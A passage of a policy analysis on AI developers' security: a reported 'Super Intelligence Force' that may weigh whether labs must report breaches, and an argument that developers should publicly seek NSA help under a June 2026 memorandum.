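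Labs might later be legally required to report security breaches. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that the group's charter proposes examining whether labs should have to notify the government of security breaches and hacks. The group has 120 days to deliver its report, so it should arrive in early 2027.

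The group has modest powers and will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A general duty to report breaches, however, would probably need an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped draft a federal AI bill, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

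### Who moves first?

Companies and the government may each leave the problem to the other, but neither can easily do without the other. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, assessed the June memorandum with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes that the security agencies are among the largest customers of a technology they "cannot replicate". Developers can get classified warnings and diplomatic protection only from the government.

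AI developers and the government depend on each other, but neither has acted quickly. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to describe where its protection falls short of what it recommends for the industry. It hopes that publicising these gaps will lead to better policy, but that depends on the government responding. The government has told its agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which leaves it to the companies to come forward.

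A developer is better placed to break the deadlock. Since June 2026, developers have been able to cite the memorandum, ask the NSA for specific help, and announce that they have asked. They can fairly say they need government help, but until one of them makes such a request publicly, that need is a poor explanation for why they don't have it.
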